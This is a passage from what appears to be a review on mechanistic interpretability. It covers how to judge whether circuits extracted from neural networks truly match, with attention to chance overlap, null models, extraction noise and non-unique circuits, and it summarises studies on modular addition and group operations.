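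- The heads work in parallel, with no edge between them.
- The earlier head feeds the later one, and there is no other route.
- The earlier head feeds the later one, which also reads the embedding. This is the induction circuit.
- The earlier head feeds the later one and also writes to the output.
- The earlier head feeds the later one, and both of these extra edges are present.

If all five were equally common, two unrelated circuits of this kind would be isomorphic one time in five. Larger circuits can differ in far more ways. There are 24 ways to connect four unlabelled nodes without a cycle, and 5,647 ways to connect six.

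Some extracted circuits are this small. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) retrains networks slightly so that a behaviour needs fewer edges. In Gemma-3-1B, this produced one circuit for induction and another for completing argument names in Python docstrings, each with three edges and five nodes. A graph of that size with no unconnected nodes can take at most three shapes: a separate edge plus a two-edge chain, fork or merge. An unlabelled match between these two circuits would therefore mean very little.

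### The expected number of chance copies

Searching a larger graph for a pattern makes chance matches more likely, because each possible placement is another opportunity. The expected number of copies is

*expected copies = number of placements × probability that all the required edges are present.*

If there are N placements, the pattern has m edges, and each edge is present independently with probability p, the expected number of copies is N × pᵐ. The formula holds even when placements share nodes or edges, because expected values add even when the events are related. This count includes copies with extra edges. The induced version forbids them, so its formula has an additional factor of (1 − p) for each edge that must be missing.

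As an illustration, take 12 layers of 12 heads, the same number as in GPT-2 small, and ignore everything except the heads. Suppose that pruning keeps each forward edge between layers at random with a probability of 0.01. A feed-forward loop is a chain with a shortcut, so A feeds B, B feeds C, and A also feeds C directly. (Despite the name, it contains no cycle.)

| Pattern | Placements | Required edges | Expected copies |
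|---|---|---|---|
| Single edge | 66 × 12² = 9,504 | 1 | 95 |
| Two-edge chain | 220 × 12³ = 380,160 | 2 | 38 |
| Feed-forward loop | 220 × 12³ = 380,160 | 3 | 0.38 |

There are 66 ways to choose two layers and 220 ways to choose three. The last row follows from the one above it, since each of the 38 chains has a 1% chance of also having the shortcut.

With an expected count of 0.38, roughly three in ten of these random graphs would contain at least one feed-forward loop. Nearly all would contain a two-edge chain.

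The expected number of loops depends heavily on how much the pruning keeps. It rises to about 3 at an edge probability of 0.02 and to about 48 at 0.05. Allowing a match to have missing edges raises it further.

Adding nodes doesn't necessarily make a match much more convincing. About 10 copies of a four-head chain are still expected by chance, because the fourth head multiplies the number of possible placements by 27 while its edge divides the expected count by 100. If the fourth head needed two edges instead of one, the expected count would be about 0.1. Densely connected patterns are much better evidence than long chains.

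Role labels reduce chance matches more than anything else in this example. If they leave three candidates for each node of the feed-forward loop, all in suitable layers, only 27 placements are possible, and the expected number of chance copies per graph falls from 0.38 to about 0.00003, or one in every 37,000 graphs.

This only works if the labels don't depend on the edges being tested, as the label "induction head" sometimes does.

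### Hubs

Real pruned graphs don't keep every edge with the same probability. Some nodes are hubs with far more connections than others, which can greatly change the calculation.

The embedding and the output are obvious candidates, and the induction circuit uses both. Its two heads have 9,504 possible placements in the example above. If all four edges had a probability of 0.01, there would be about 0.0001 expected copies. Now suppose that pruning keeps 20% of the edges from the embedding to heads and from heads to the output, but still only 1% of those between heads:

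*9,504 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.76.*

This graph would have about 153 edges. A researcher who compared it with random graphs that had as many edges, spread evenly, would expect only 0.0006 copies and underestimate the chance of a match by a factor of more than 1,000.

Hubs can also undo the benefit of role labels. The heads that researchers manage to label often have high scores, and these heads may keep more of their edges. If the candidates in the labelled example keep 20% of the edges among them instead of 1%, the expected number of loops rises from 0.00003 to 0.22.

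### Choosing a null model

A null model is a random comparison that shows how much similarity would arise without a shared mechanism. The simplest one, which goes wrong above, preserves only the number of edges.

A better random baseline also preserves each node's degree, meaning its numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. A program can do this by repeatedly picking two edges, A → B and C → D, and replacing them with A → D and C → B if both new edges still run forward. Enough swaps randomize the wiring without changing any node's degree. Researchers can also draw random circuits with the same mix of heads and MLP layers. They can also make high-scoring components more likely to appear in the random circuits, as Sheng and Fu do for their Lean transformers.

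A strict null can also remove some of the real signal. If a head is a hub because both networks use it for the same mechanism, preserving its degree builds part of that mechanism into the null. It makes sense to report more than one null and to be most confident in matches that stand out against all of them.

For separately trained networks, the random graphs also have to go through the same matching procedure as the real ones. A program that searches for the pairing with the highest overlap will find some overlap even between random graphs. Comparing the best pairing of two real circuits with an arbitrary pairing of two random ones would therefore exaggerate how similar the real circuits are.

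### Network motifs

Biologists have dealt with a version of this problem for more than twenty years. In 2002, Ron Milo, Uri Alon and colleagues introduced network motifs, which are small wiring patterns that occur much more often in a network than in randomised versions of it. The usual measure is a z-score:

*z = (copies in the real network − average copies in the random networks) / standard deviation across the random networks.*

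One of the best-known motifs is the feed-forward loop in bacterial gene networks, where one gene regulates another both directly and through a third. The induction circuit contains the same pattern, because the embedding feeds the induction head both directly and through the previous-token head.

The method is easy to apply to attribution graphs, which show how strongly the learned features active on one prompt influence each other and the model's output. An informal count covered 99 of these graphs in nine categories, including arithmetic, code and factual recall. In all 99 graphs, feed-forward loops were more common than in the randomised graphs, with an average z-score of 25.7. They were abundant both when a model named the capital of the state containing Dallas and when it refused to explain how to make a bomb.

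The z-scores are probably too high. The randomised graphs were supposed to contain only forward edges, but in the same count, two-way connections were far rarer in the real graphs than in the random ones. If all the random edges ran forward, there would be no two-way connections in either. The randomisation therefore seems to have allowed backward edges, which makes feed-forward loops rarer in the random graphs. Three nodes all connected by forward edges always form a feed-forward loop, but with random directions, one in four such triangles is a cycle instead.

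We should expect feed-forward loops to be common, though. If A influences B and B influences C, A can usually influence C directly as well, through the residual stream. Finding such a loop in two networks is therefore little evidence that their circuits match. The full set of motif scores doesn't distinguish tasks well either. The average profiles of any two task categories had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, although the strength of individual motifs varied between categories.

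A high z-score means that a pattern is more common than the null model predicts, but the pattern may still be present everywhere. To link it to a specific mechanism, researchers also need to show that the pattern is absent where the mechanism is absent.

### Circuits for other tasks as a baseline

One way to test this is to compare circuits for unrelated tasks in the same network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does this for six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge.

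For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers kept the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples. With one attribution method, EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56.

High overlap between circuits is much less impressive when the null model accounts for the types of components they contain. In Gemma 2 2B, a typical circuit has about 24 of the model's 234 components, and two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05. But roughly 22 of the 24 are MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 of those, so two random circuits with the same composition would overlap by about 0.63. The overlaps reported for the Gemma 2 models start at 0.62, so the large share of MLP blocks is enough to explain the lowest ones.

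The paper also tests the circuits by ablation, comparing each one with a random set of components from outside the circuit, matched in number and mix of types. For circuits found with EAP-IG, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating the random set, and the difference averaged 56% of the model's normal accuracy.

The match isn't always possible. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for its control, so some of the extra damage from removing the circuit may come from removing MLP blocks instead of heads.

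Ablating another task's circuit is a more revealing comparison. The researchers took the loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit and subtracted the average loss from ablating the other five:

| Nodes in the circuit | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

With circuits found by EAP-IG, ablating a different task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. So a circuit can do much better than a random control without being specific to its task.

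The shared components seem to be general machinery. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and 3 heads appeared in all six circuits. One of these heads directed about 76% of its attention to the start-of-text token. According to the paper, earlier work had treated shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm, including a 78% overlap in heads between indirect object identification and a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 medium. That inference is weaker if many of the same components also appear for addition.

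Removing the shared components and comparing the rest does not reliably fix this. The researchers ablated the components that belonged to only one of the two circuits, using a stricter definition that counted a component only if it appeared for every example. For addition, this removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, as expected of a mechanism specific to addition. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the remaining components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

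Using neurons as nodes reduces the overlap to nearly zero for most pairs of tasks, but a task's circuit then contains a median of only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a single example, compared with 88.6% when the nodes are heads and MLP blocks. Sparse features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons. For indirect object identification, ablating the 256 features shared across examples left accuracy at 100%, and the researchers conclude that these features encode the sentence template. If so, two networks could share all of them and still choose the right name in different ways.

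The attribution method affected overlap even more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. A high overlap between two networks' circuits could therefore come from using the same method on both.

### Overlap as a multiple of chance

Few studies report an overlap together with its random expectation, and Senthil Kumar is a useful exception. His procedure ranks a network's edges, removes the weakest, and trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the original outputs through the edges that remain. It keeps a cut only if accuracy on the task and general language performance stay within set limits. He ran it three times for each of four tasks in eight models and compared the resulting circuits:

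| Task | Edge Jaccard | Multiple of chance | Share of smaller circuit found in larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.53 | 205 | 0.93 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.68 | 59 | 0.89 |
| Induction | 0.83 | 243 | 0.95 |
| Docstring completion | 0.76 | 45 | 0.94 |

The numbers are medians. "Chance" is the expected overlap between two random sets of edges with the same sizes as the real circuits.

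The three runs for each task and model start from the same trained checkpoint and use the same data and graph, so the seeds vary only the condensation run, not the trained network. Senthil Kumar describes this as a test of "optimization stability" and says he hasn't tested whether the same circuits appear in other checkpoints. Because the runs share a checkpoint, their edges don't need to be paired up.

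The multiples are hard to compare with one another. Docstring circuits overlap more than those for indirect object identification, but their multiple is less than a quarter as large. This is because the random expectation depends on the sizes of the circuit and the graph. Two random sets of k edges from a graph of n edges share k²/n on average, so their Jaccard overlap is about

*k / (2n − k).*

For indirect object identification, the typical circuit in GPT-2 small had 58 of 2,041 edges, which gives a chance overlap of 0.014. This graph is smaller than the usual one with 32,000 edges because all the heads in a layer share one input node. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit had 18 of 8,993 edges, which gives a chance overlap of 0.001. The same overlap of 0.53 would be 37 times chance in GPT-2 and about 530 times chance in Llama. A researcher could raise the multiple just by using a more detailed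 graph whose extra edges no circuit would use.

The null model is also weak because it treats every edge in the graph as equally likely to survive. Senthil Kumar ranked the edges of the original models by attribution and found that, in the median case, the top 13% included every edge of the condensed circuit. If the edges in both runs were drawn only from that 13%, their expected overlap would be roughly eight times higher, and the multiple of 205 would fall below 30. That is still well above chance, but even this comparison treats all edges in the top 13% as equally likely to survive.

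Jaccard overlap is also necessarily low when the runs produce circuits of very different sizes. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the three circuits had 8 edges and the largest had 267. Even if the largest circuit contained every edge of the smallest, their Jaccard overlap would be only 0.03.

A further control tests whether similar heads would work just as well. Senthil Kumar took each head that fed the output and replaced its edge to the output with one from another head in the same layer, which kept the number of edges and their source layers the same. Accuracy fell by a median of 62 percentage points, and 30 of the 32 circuits did no better than guessing. This is stronger evidence that the choice of heads matters than overlap at any multiple of chance, because it tests what the heads do for the task.

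## How much extracted circuits differ within one network

Extracting a circuit twice from the same network for the same task often gives two different results. The usual size of this difference is the noise floor, and a difference of that size between circuits from two networks is not evidence that the networks' mechanisms differ.

The two extractions might disagree because the procedure is noisy or because the network contains several circuits that pass every test. More data could reduce the disagreement only in the first case.

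### Several valid circuits in one small network

An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate fits the evidence and meets the criteria for judging explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) borrowed this idea from statistics and tested it on networks small enough to check every candidate. They trained multi-layer perceptrons, which have only fully connected layers, on Boolean functions such as XOR. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

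One strategy is to find a circuit and then work out which logic gates it implements. An explanation is accepted if the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour and its activations consistently match the proposed gates. Another strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. This is tested by changing a variable in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then checking whether the outputs still agree.

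Both strategies produced several incompatible explanations. More than one circuit reproduced the behaviour without error, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and more than one algorithm passed the intervention test in the same network.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose one hidden unit is active unless both inputs are false, a second is active only if both are true, and the output is on when the first is active and the second is not. The first unit is an OR gate if its activity means "true" and a NOR gate if it means "false", in which case the output is also a NOR gate. The two interpretations differ only in how they label the first unit's states. Circuits that use different units are a bigger problem for comparing wiring. Two networks could each contain the same two valid circuits, and a researcher who extracted one circuit from the first network and the other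 from the second would wrongly conclude that the networks differ.

Larger networks, longer training, added noise and training on several tasks did not remove the problem. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026), a workshop paper that also trains small networks on Boolean tasks, finds that wider hidden layers significantly increase the number of equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Task complexity was a strong predictor of uniqueness, and simpler tasks left networks with one causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits.

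Language models are far too large to search exhaustively, but researchers can still search deliberately for alternative circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) penalises overlap between discovery runs and finds circuits that perform well on standard tasks while sharing little structure. It also describes a subgraph with only three edges, no single one of which is indispensable. An ordinary extraction method, without the penalty, might not find these low-overlap alternatives.

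Méloux et al. suggest that uniqueness may not matter if the goal is to predict or control a network. It does matter for the claim that two networks have different circuits.

### Changing the data and the settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary, starting with the scores used to decide which edges to keep. In GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of each edge for each input, and the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. With attribution patching, a fast approximation that many studies use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Extraction methods average these scores over a limited set of prompts and then apply a cutoff, so a small change in the average can add or remove an edge.

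They then extracted 330 circuits from GPT-2 small for the Greater-Than task, in which the model has to predict a year later than the one in the prompt. They varied the data, the scoring method, the way of averaging scores, the intervention and the pruning. Of the network's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit. About half of those appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30%. The paper puts the number that appeared in over 80% at seven, but its own table lists only four. (Seven is the number above 70%.)

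The extractions all excluded the same 98%-plus of the network but differed on most of the remainder. This much disagreement overstates the noise floor for a study that keeps its settings fixed, though it is a reason for caution when comparing circuits from papers that used different settings.

The researchers also kept the settings fixed and changed only the data. They used bootstrap resampling, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. They did this 100 times and measured the Jaccard overlap between the circuits' edges. The table also gives the circuit error, or how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's:

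| Model | Task | Mean overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object identification | 0.67 | 11% |
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Greater-Than | 0.42 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Indirect object identification | 0.39 | 66% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Greater-Than | 0.33 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Indirect object identification | 0.34 | 69% |
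| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Subject-verb agreement | 0.69 | 75% |

The average overlap was 0.561. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of these eight cases reaches it.

The Llama results for indirect object identification and subject-verb agreement are weak evidence of multiple valid circuits, because those circuits' answers differed from the model's on most inputs. The Greater-Than results are stronger evidence. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, one group of settings produced a circuit with 28 edges and an error of 19%, while another produced one with 10 edges and an error of 20%. The reported overlap of 0.086 means that the two circuits shared only three edges, although they reproduced the model's answers about equally well.

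According to the paper, instability on this scale is consistent with non-identifiability, but some of it may come from limited data or inaccurate scores, which better methods could fix.

### Different edges, the same copying

Neither explanation settles whether two differently wired circuits do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this by varying how common the input words were, which should not change the task. A Pythia model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. Four conditions each use words from a different frequency band, based on how often the words occur in Pythia's training data. A fifth samples words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The researchers used only lowercase words and matched their lengths, because rare words tend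 to be longer and are more often capitalised.

They ran ACDC three times per condition, with freshly sampled words each time, on five models. This gave 75 circuits. In the table below, "own" means that the circuits come from the same condition, or that the researchers tested a circuit on the condition it came from:

| Model | Edge overlap, own | Edge overlap, other | Accuracy, own | Accuracy, other |
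|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from the same condition overlapped slightly more than circuits from different conditions in every model. The difference was statistically reliable, but it was only 0.51 to 1.56 times the standard deviation of the overlap across repeated draws. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits extracted for rare words would differ almost as much as one for rare words and one for common words, which would overlap by about 0.37. Someone who extracted only one circuit of each kind might therefore infer two mechanisms from a difference that is mostly variation between extractions.

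Differences between repeated extractions had almost no effect on performance. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions for a condition. Yet across the five models, circuits tested on another draw from the same condition averaged 99.0% to 101.7% of their accuracy on the draw used to extract them.

The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the final position with one from a run on words of another frequency. In models above 70M parameters, the prediction followed the substituted run at least 94% of the time, and this rate was almost the same when both runs used words from the same frequency band. This is better evidence of a shared computation than equal accuracy is, because two unrelated computations could be equally accurate.

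One of the paper's tests is less informative than it sounds. It adds "band-specific" edges to the core of edges that all five conditions share. Other bands get 81% to 97% of the benefit that the edges' own band gets. But that benefit equals the whole gap between the core and a complete circuit, even though the paper reports elsewhere that edges selected in only one condition contribute almost nothing. So the test seems to have added all of a circuit's edges outside the core, which would make it another comparison of complete circuits.

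Transfer between frequency bands was also uneven. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92.1% on higher-frequency words, but circuits from the higher-frequency bands scored only 71.7% on lower-frequency words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the low-frequency circuits were larger and contained more of the other circuits' edges. On subject-verb agreement, the higher-frequency circuits transferred better in four of the five models, so a general effect of word frequency is less likely. Still, some high-frequency circuits lack edges that help with rarer words, so the circuits aren't fully interchangeable.

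To check that their test could detect differences, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model must copy from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing after the other. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the test found differences in both wiring and function.

When extracting circuits for comparison, keeping only the edges found in every extraction can discard most of the mechanism. The edges shared by all five conditions recovered 71% of a circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges selected in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit in models with more than 70M parameters. One would expect both results if the network has several routes for the same information and ACDC keeps different ones each time.

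Many studies test a circuit's faithfulness while preserving every outgoing connection of its components, including edges that the extraction removed. The other finding is that doing this in Pythia-1.4B raised the shared core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. A high score on such a test supports the choice of components but gives little evidence about the edges between them, so it can't justify comparing two circuits edge by edge.

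### Variants of one task that use different mechanisms

Word frequency is a mild change, and other changes to the inputs have larger effects. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests whether circuits transfer between variants of a task that differ in syntax, complexity or subject matter, such as indirect object identification with two people or three. Each circuit keeps the top 5% of edges. A circuit fails to transfer if it is less faithful on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than a noise floor that the researchers estimate by resampling the test prompts.

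| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (136 pairs) | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, where the model must recall which object was in which box, circuits that differed in wiring also differed in function. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Overlap between circuits fell with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth.

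The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. All nine pairs transferred in both directions on sequence completion, the task most like the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used. Most failures came from tasks where a model could plausibly handle some prompts differently from others.

Overlap was a poor predictor of which pairs would transfer. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that did not transfer.

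The noise floor in this study accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between repeated extractions, so some failures could come from an unrepresentative circuit. The near-perfect transfer between repeated extractions in Pythia makes this less worrying, although that study used a different extraction method and an easier task. When transfer fails in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may only partly overlap.

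The same paper shows that extracting a single circuit for two tasks can hide the differences between their separate circuits. The researchers extracted one circuit from Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as that of the circuit extracted for each task alone. Those separate circuits failed on each other's task, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. A faithful circuit may therefore combine two mechanisms, and changing the mix of prompts could change its edges even if the network stays the same.

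### The Lean benchmark

Natural-language prompts make it hard to know whether two variants are the same task. Sheng and Fu avoid this problem with a synthetic Lean benchmark whose rules they write themselves. Each prompt lists known facts and a goal, and the model must produce the next command of the proof. Given proofs of *p* and *q*, for example, it might have to prove "*p* and *q*". Four of the nine tasks use a single rule like this, and five combine rules, as in "(*p* and *q*) or *r*". Sheng and Fu randomize the names and irrelevant facts but keep the rules fixed.

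The main models have eight layers with 128 heads each and about 416 million parameters. From each checkpoint, the researchers extract the three graphs described earlier. They call the compact one the core circuit, the broader one the extended support graph, and the one pruned to a loss limit the fixed-loss pruning graph.

The researchers mainly compared the dense and 75%-sparse checkpoints. On prompts that both checkpoints solved, the high overlap in their top-ten heads almost disappeared once the researchers broke ties at random. The same happened on prompts that both narrowly failed, where the overlap fell from 0.554 to 0.027. In a separate analysis that scored individual weights and had no ties at the cutoff, the head overlap was 0.00585, compared with 0.00534 for heads chosen at random.

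The researchers also compared connections, grouping them by layer, by the types of component they join and by whether those components belong to the single-rule circuits, the combined-rule circuits or both. The overlap between the top ten groups was 0.163 on solved prompts and 0.142 on near misses. A random baseline that favours groups with high scores in each checkpoint gave 0.155 and 0.137, so the observed overlap was not distinguishable from chance. The groups don't depend on head numbers, so arbitrary numbering can't explain this result. But the baseline can count some real similarity as chance. At the other sparsity levels, overlap on solved prompts exceeded the baseline.

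Repeated extraction from the same checkpoint gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, compared with 0.163 between checkpoints. This gap is weaker evidence of different circuits than it looks, because random sets of the same size already overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse checkpoint. Most of the apparent repeatability there would therefore have arisen by chance. The rankings of the groups agreed more than chance would predict, which suggests that the extraction finds something repeatable that the top-ten overlap mostly misses. A noise floor should be compared with its own random baseline, since a high value may only mean that there were few groups to choose from.

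Some conclusions were more robust. Sheng and Fu trained models further with reinforcement learning from three different starting points and ranked their circuits by size. The ranking was the same across repeated extractions of the core circuit, and the ranking for the other two graphs didn't depend on whether a head's query and key shared a node. But a looser loss limit did change the ranking for the pruning graph, and circuits of the same size can have no components in common.

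The clearest result came from a direct test of components found in the circuits for combined rules but not in those for the single rules involved. Ablating all of these components in the sparse model lowered accuracy on the five combined tasks from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, while accuracy on the matching single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. The combined tasks therefore depended on the extra components, though to widely varying degrees.

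Sheng and Fu recommend that every circuit study state which graph it extracted, the extraction rule and cutoff, how it scored components and broke ties, and its random baseline. It should also state how it represented queries and keys, at what level it compared circuits, and which control experiments limit its claim. Tie-breaking alone, which few readers would think to ask about, changed one overlap by a factor of more than 20.

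### Which differences to discount

A researcher can safely discount edges that appear in one extraction and not the next. In the Pythia models, 87% to 93% of the edges found in only one condition appeared in just one of that condition's three extractions. Differences between circuits from different papers also deserve little weight unless the papers used the same settings, because settings alone can leave two circuits from one network with almost no overlap. Differences in which heads make a top-ten list deserve little weight when many heads have equal scores.

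However, a repeatable difference is not necessarily meaningful. The gap between frequency bands was small but statistically reliable, and the researchers found no reliable evidence of a corresponding difference in computation. If a network has two routes that do the same job, a slight change in the prompts can consistently make extraction more likely to find one of them.

Differences in functional tests are much harder to discount. If a circuit fails on another variant by more than resampling can explain, or if ablating its extra components damages one task and spares another, the difference in wiring probably reflects a real difference in how the network handles those inputs. This is true even when the circuits overlap heavily, since the pairs that transferred in only one direction overlapped as much as those that transferred in both.

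These transfer tests are easy within one network because both circuits are drawn from the same set of connections. To run network A's circuit inside network B, researchers must first decide which components correspond, and a failure could then mean that the pairing was wrong. They can still measure the noise floor in each network separately and ablate matching parts in both to see whether this impairs the same behaviour.

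## What comparisons of separately trained networks have found

Researchers have compared separately trained networks most thoroughly on small mathematical tasks, where they can try to work out the whole algorithm and test every possible input. The best-known of these studies date from 2023, and later work has revised some of their conclusions. Comparisons of language and vision models cover more realistic behaviour but explain less of each network.

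### Group operations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in succession has the same effect as a single operation in the set, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two elements, a and b, and must output the combined element, ab.

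A representation assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. Chughtai and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses this:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹).

The score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

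Most groups have several basic representations, and each can support its own copy of the algorithm. For reorderings of five objects, the simplest representation records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, so it can rule out just half of the 120 answers. Another uses 4×4 matrices and identifies the answer uniquely. The most closely studied network used these two, with seven neurons for the first and 119 for the second. Removing the 4×4 version of ρ(ab) from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

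They then trained the same architecture from 50 random seeds. Most often a network learned two representations, typically the same two, but some learned others and some learned more than two. The researchers expected networks to learn simple representations rather than complex ones, but found only a rough tendency to do so. They also studied seven groups with four seeds each, using both multi-layer perceptrons and transformers. The transformers consistently learned fewer representations, despite having more parameters.

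Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share underlying principles, and against strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits. Researchers could still list the representations available for a group, as a periodic table lists elements, but could not predict which ones a given network would use.

Other tests of sameness would group these networks differently. If each cluster of neurons that handles one representation counts as a node, all networks with two representations have the same wiring, whichever two they learned. Each has two parallel branches from the embeddings to the output. A network with three representations has an extra branch, so it fails an exact test against these networks but could pass an approximate one. The result of matching by role depends on how the role is described. Every cluster fits "multiplies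 representation matrices", but networks that never learned the representation for even and odd have no cluster that fits "tracks even and odd".

The evidence for the algorithm is weaker for cyclic groups, where combining two elements is the same as modular addition. When the researchers kept only the terms that the algorithm predicts, the average loss of transformers on addition modulo 118 rose from about 0.0000002 to 0.26. That loss is still far better than guessing, but the increase suggests that the networks also rely on something else. For reorderings of five or six objects, the same restriction lowered the loss.

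### One or two algorithms for modular addition

An earlier study led by Neel Nanda found that a transformer adds numbers modulo a fixed number by placing them around a circle and adding their angles, much as the hour hand of a clock moves from 10 to 1 in three hours. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the Clock algorithm and describe an alternative, the Pizza algorithm, which uses the point halfway between the two numbers.

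On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 8 + 8 both equal 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of 8 and 8 is at 8 o'clock, so both are on the line through 2 and 8. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on this line, so the network can get the answer by finding which line the midpoint is closest to. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross.

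The two algorithms score a possible answer c differently:

*Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))*

*Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))*

Here w sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks to zero as the two input numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of inputs, and three together gave it for 91.4%.

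Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish the algorithms that networks learned for addition modulo 59. Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the embeddings of the two inputs, a and b, affect an answer's score in the same way. Distance irrelevance is low if the right answer's score depends strongly on the difference between a and b.

| Network | Algorithm | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
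|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with constant attention | Pizza | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Standard transformer | Clock | 33.36% | 0.85 |

The Clock needs to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values. When the researchers blended constant and normal attention, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of normal attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share.

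These results became a standard counterexample to universality. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* cites them when it describes the evidence on circuits as mixed. But Clock and Pizza describe only networks whose embeddings form circles. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, the embeddings formed circles in 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left these cases for future work.

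Two later papers argue that the difference between Clock and Pizza is more superficial than it first appeared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both follow the same abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders, so the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 11. The modulus 59 is prime and can't be split exactly in this way, but a neuron with frequency 15 responds to numbers spaced about four apart (59/15). A cluster of these neurons narrows the answer to certain positions in a repeating cycle, and clusters with other cycles rule out the remaining wrong answers.

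Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice. They start from a simple formula for the input to a neuron in the first layer after attention:

*N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂).*

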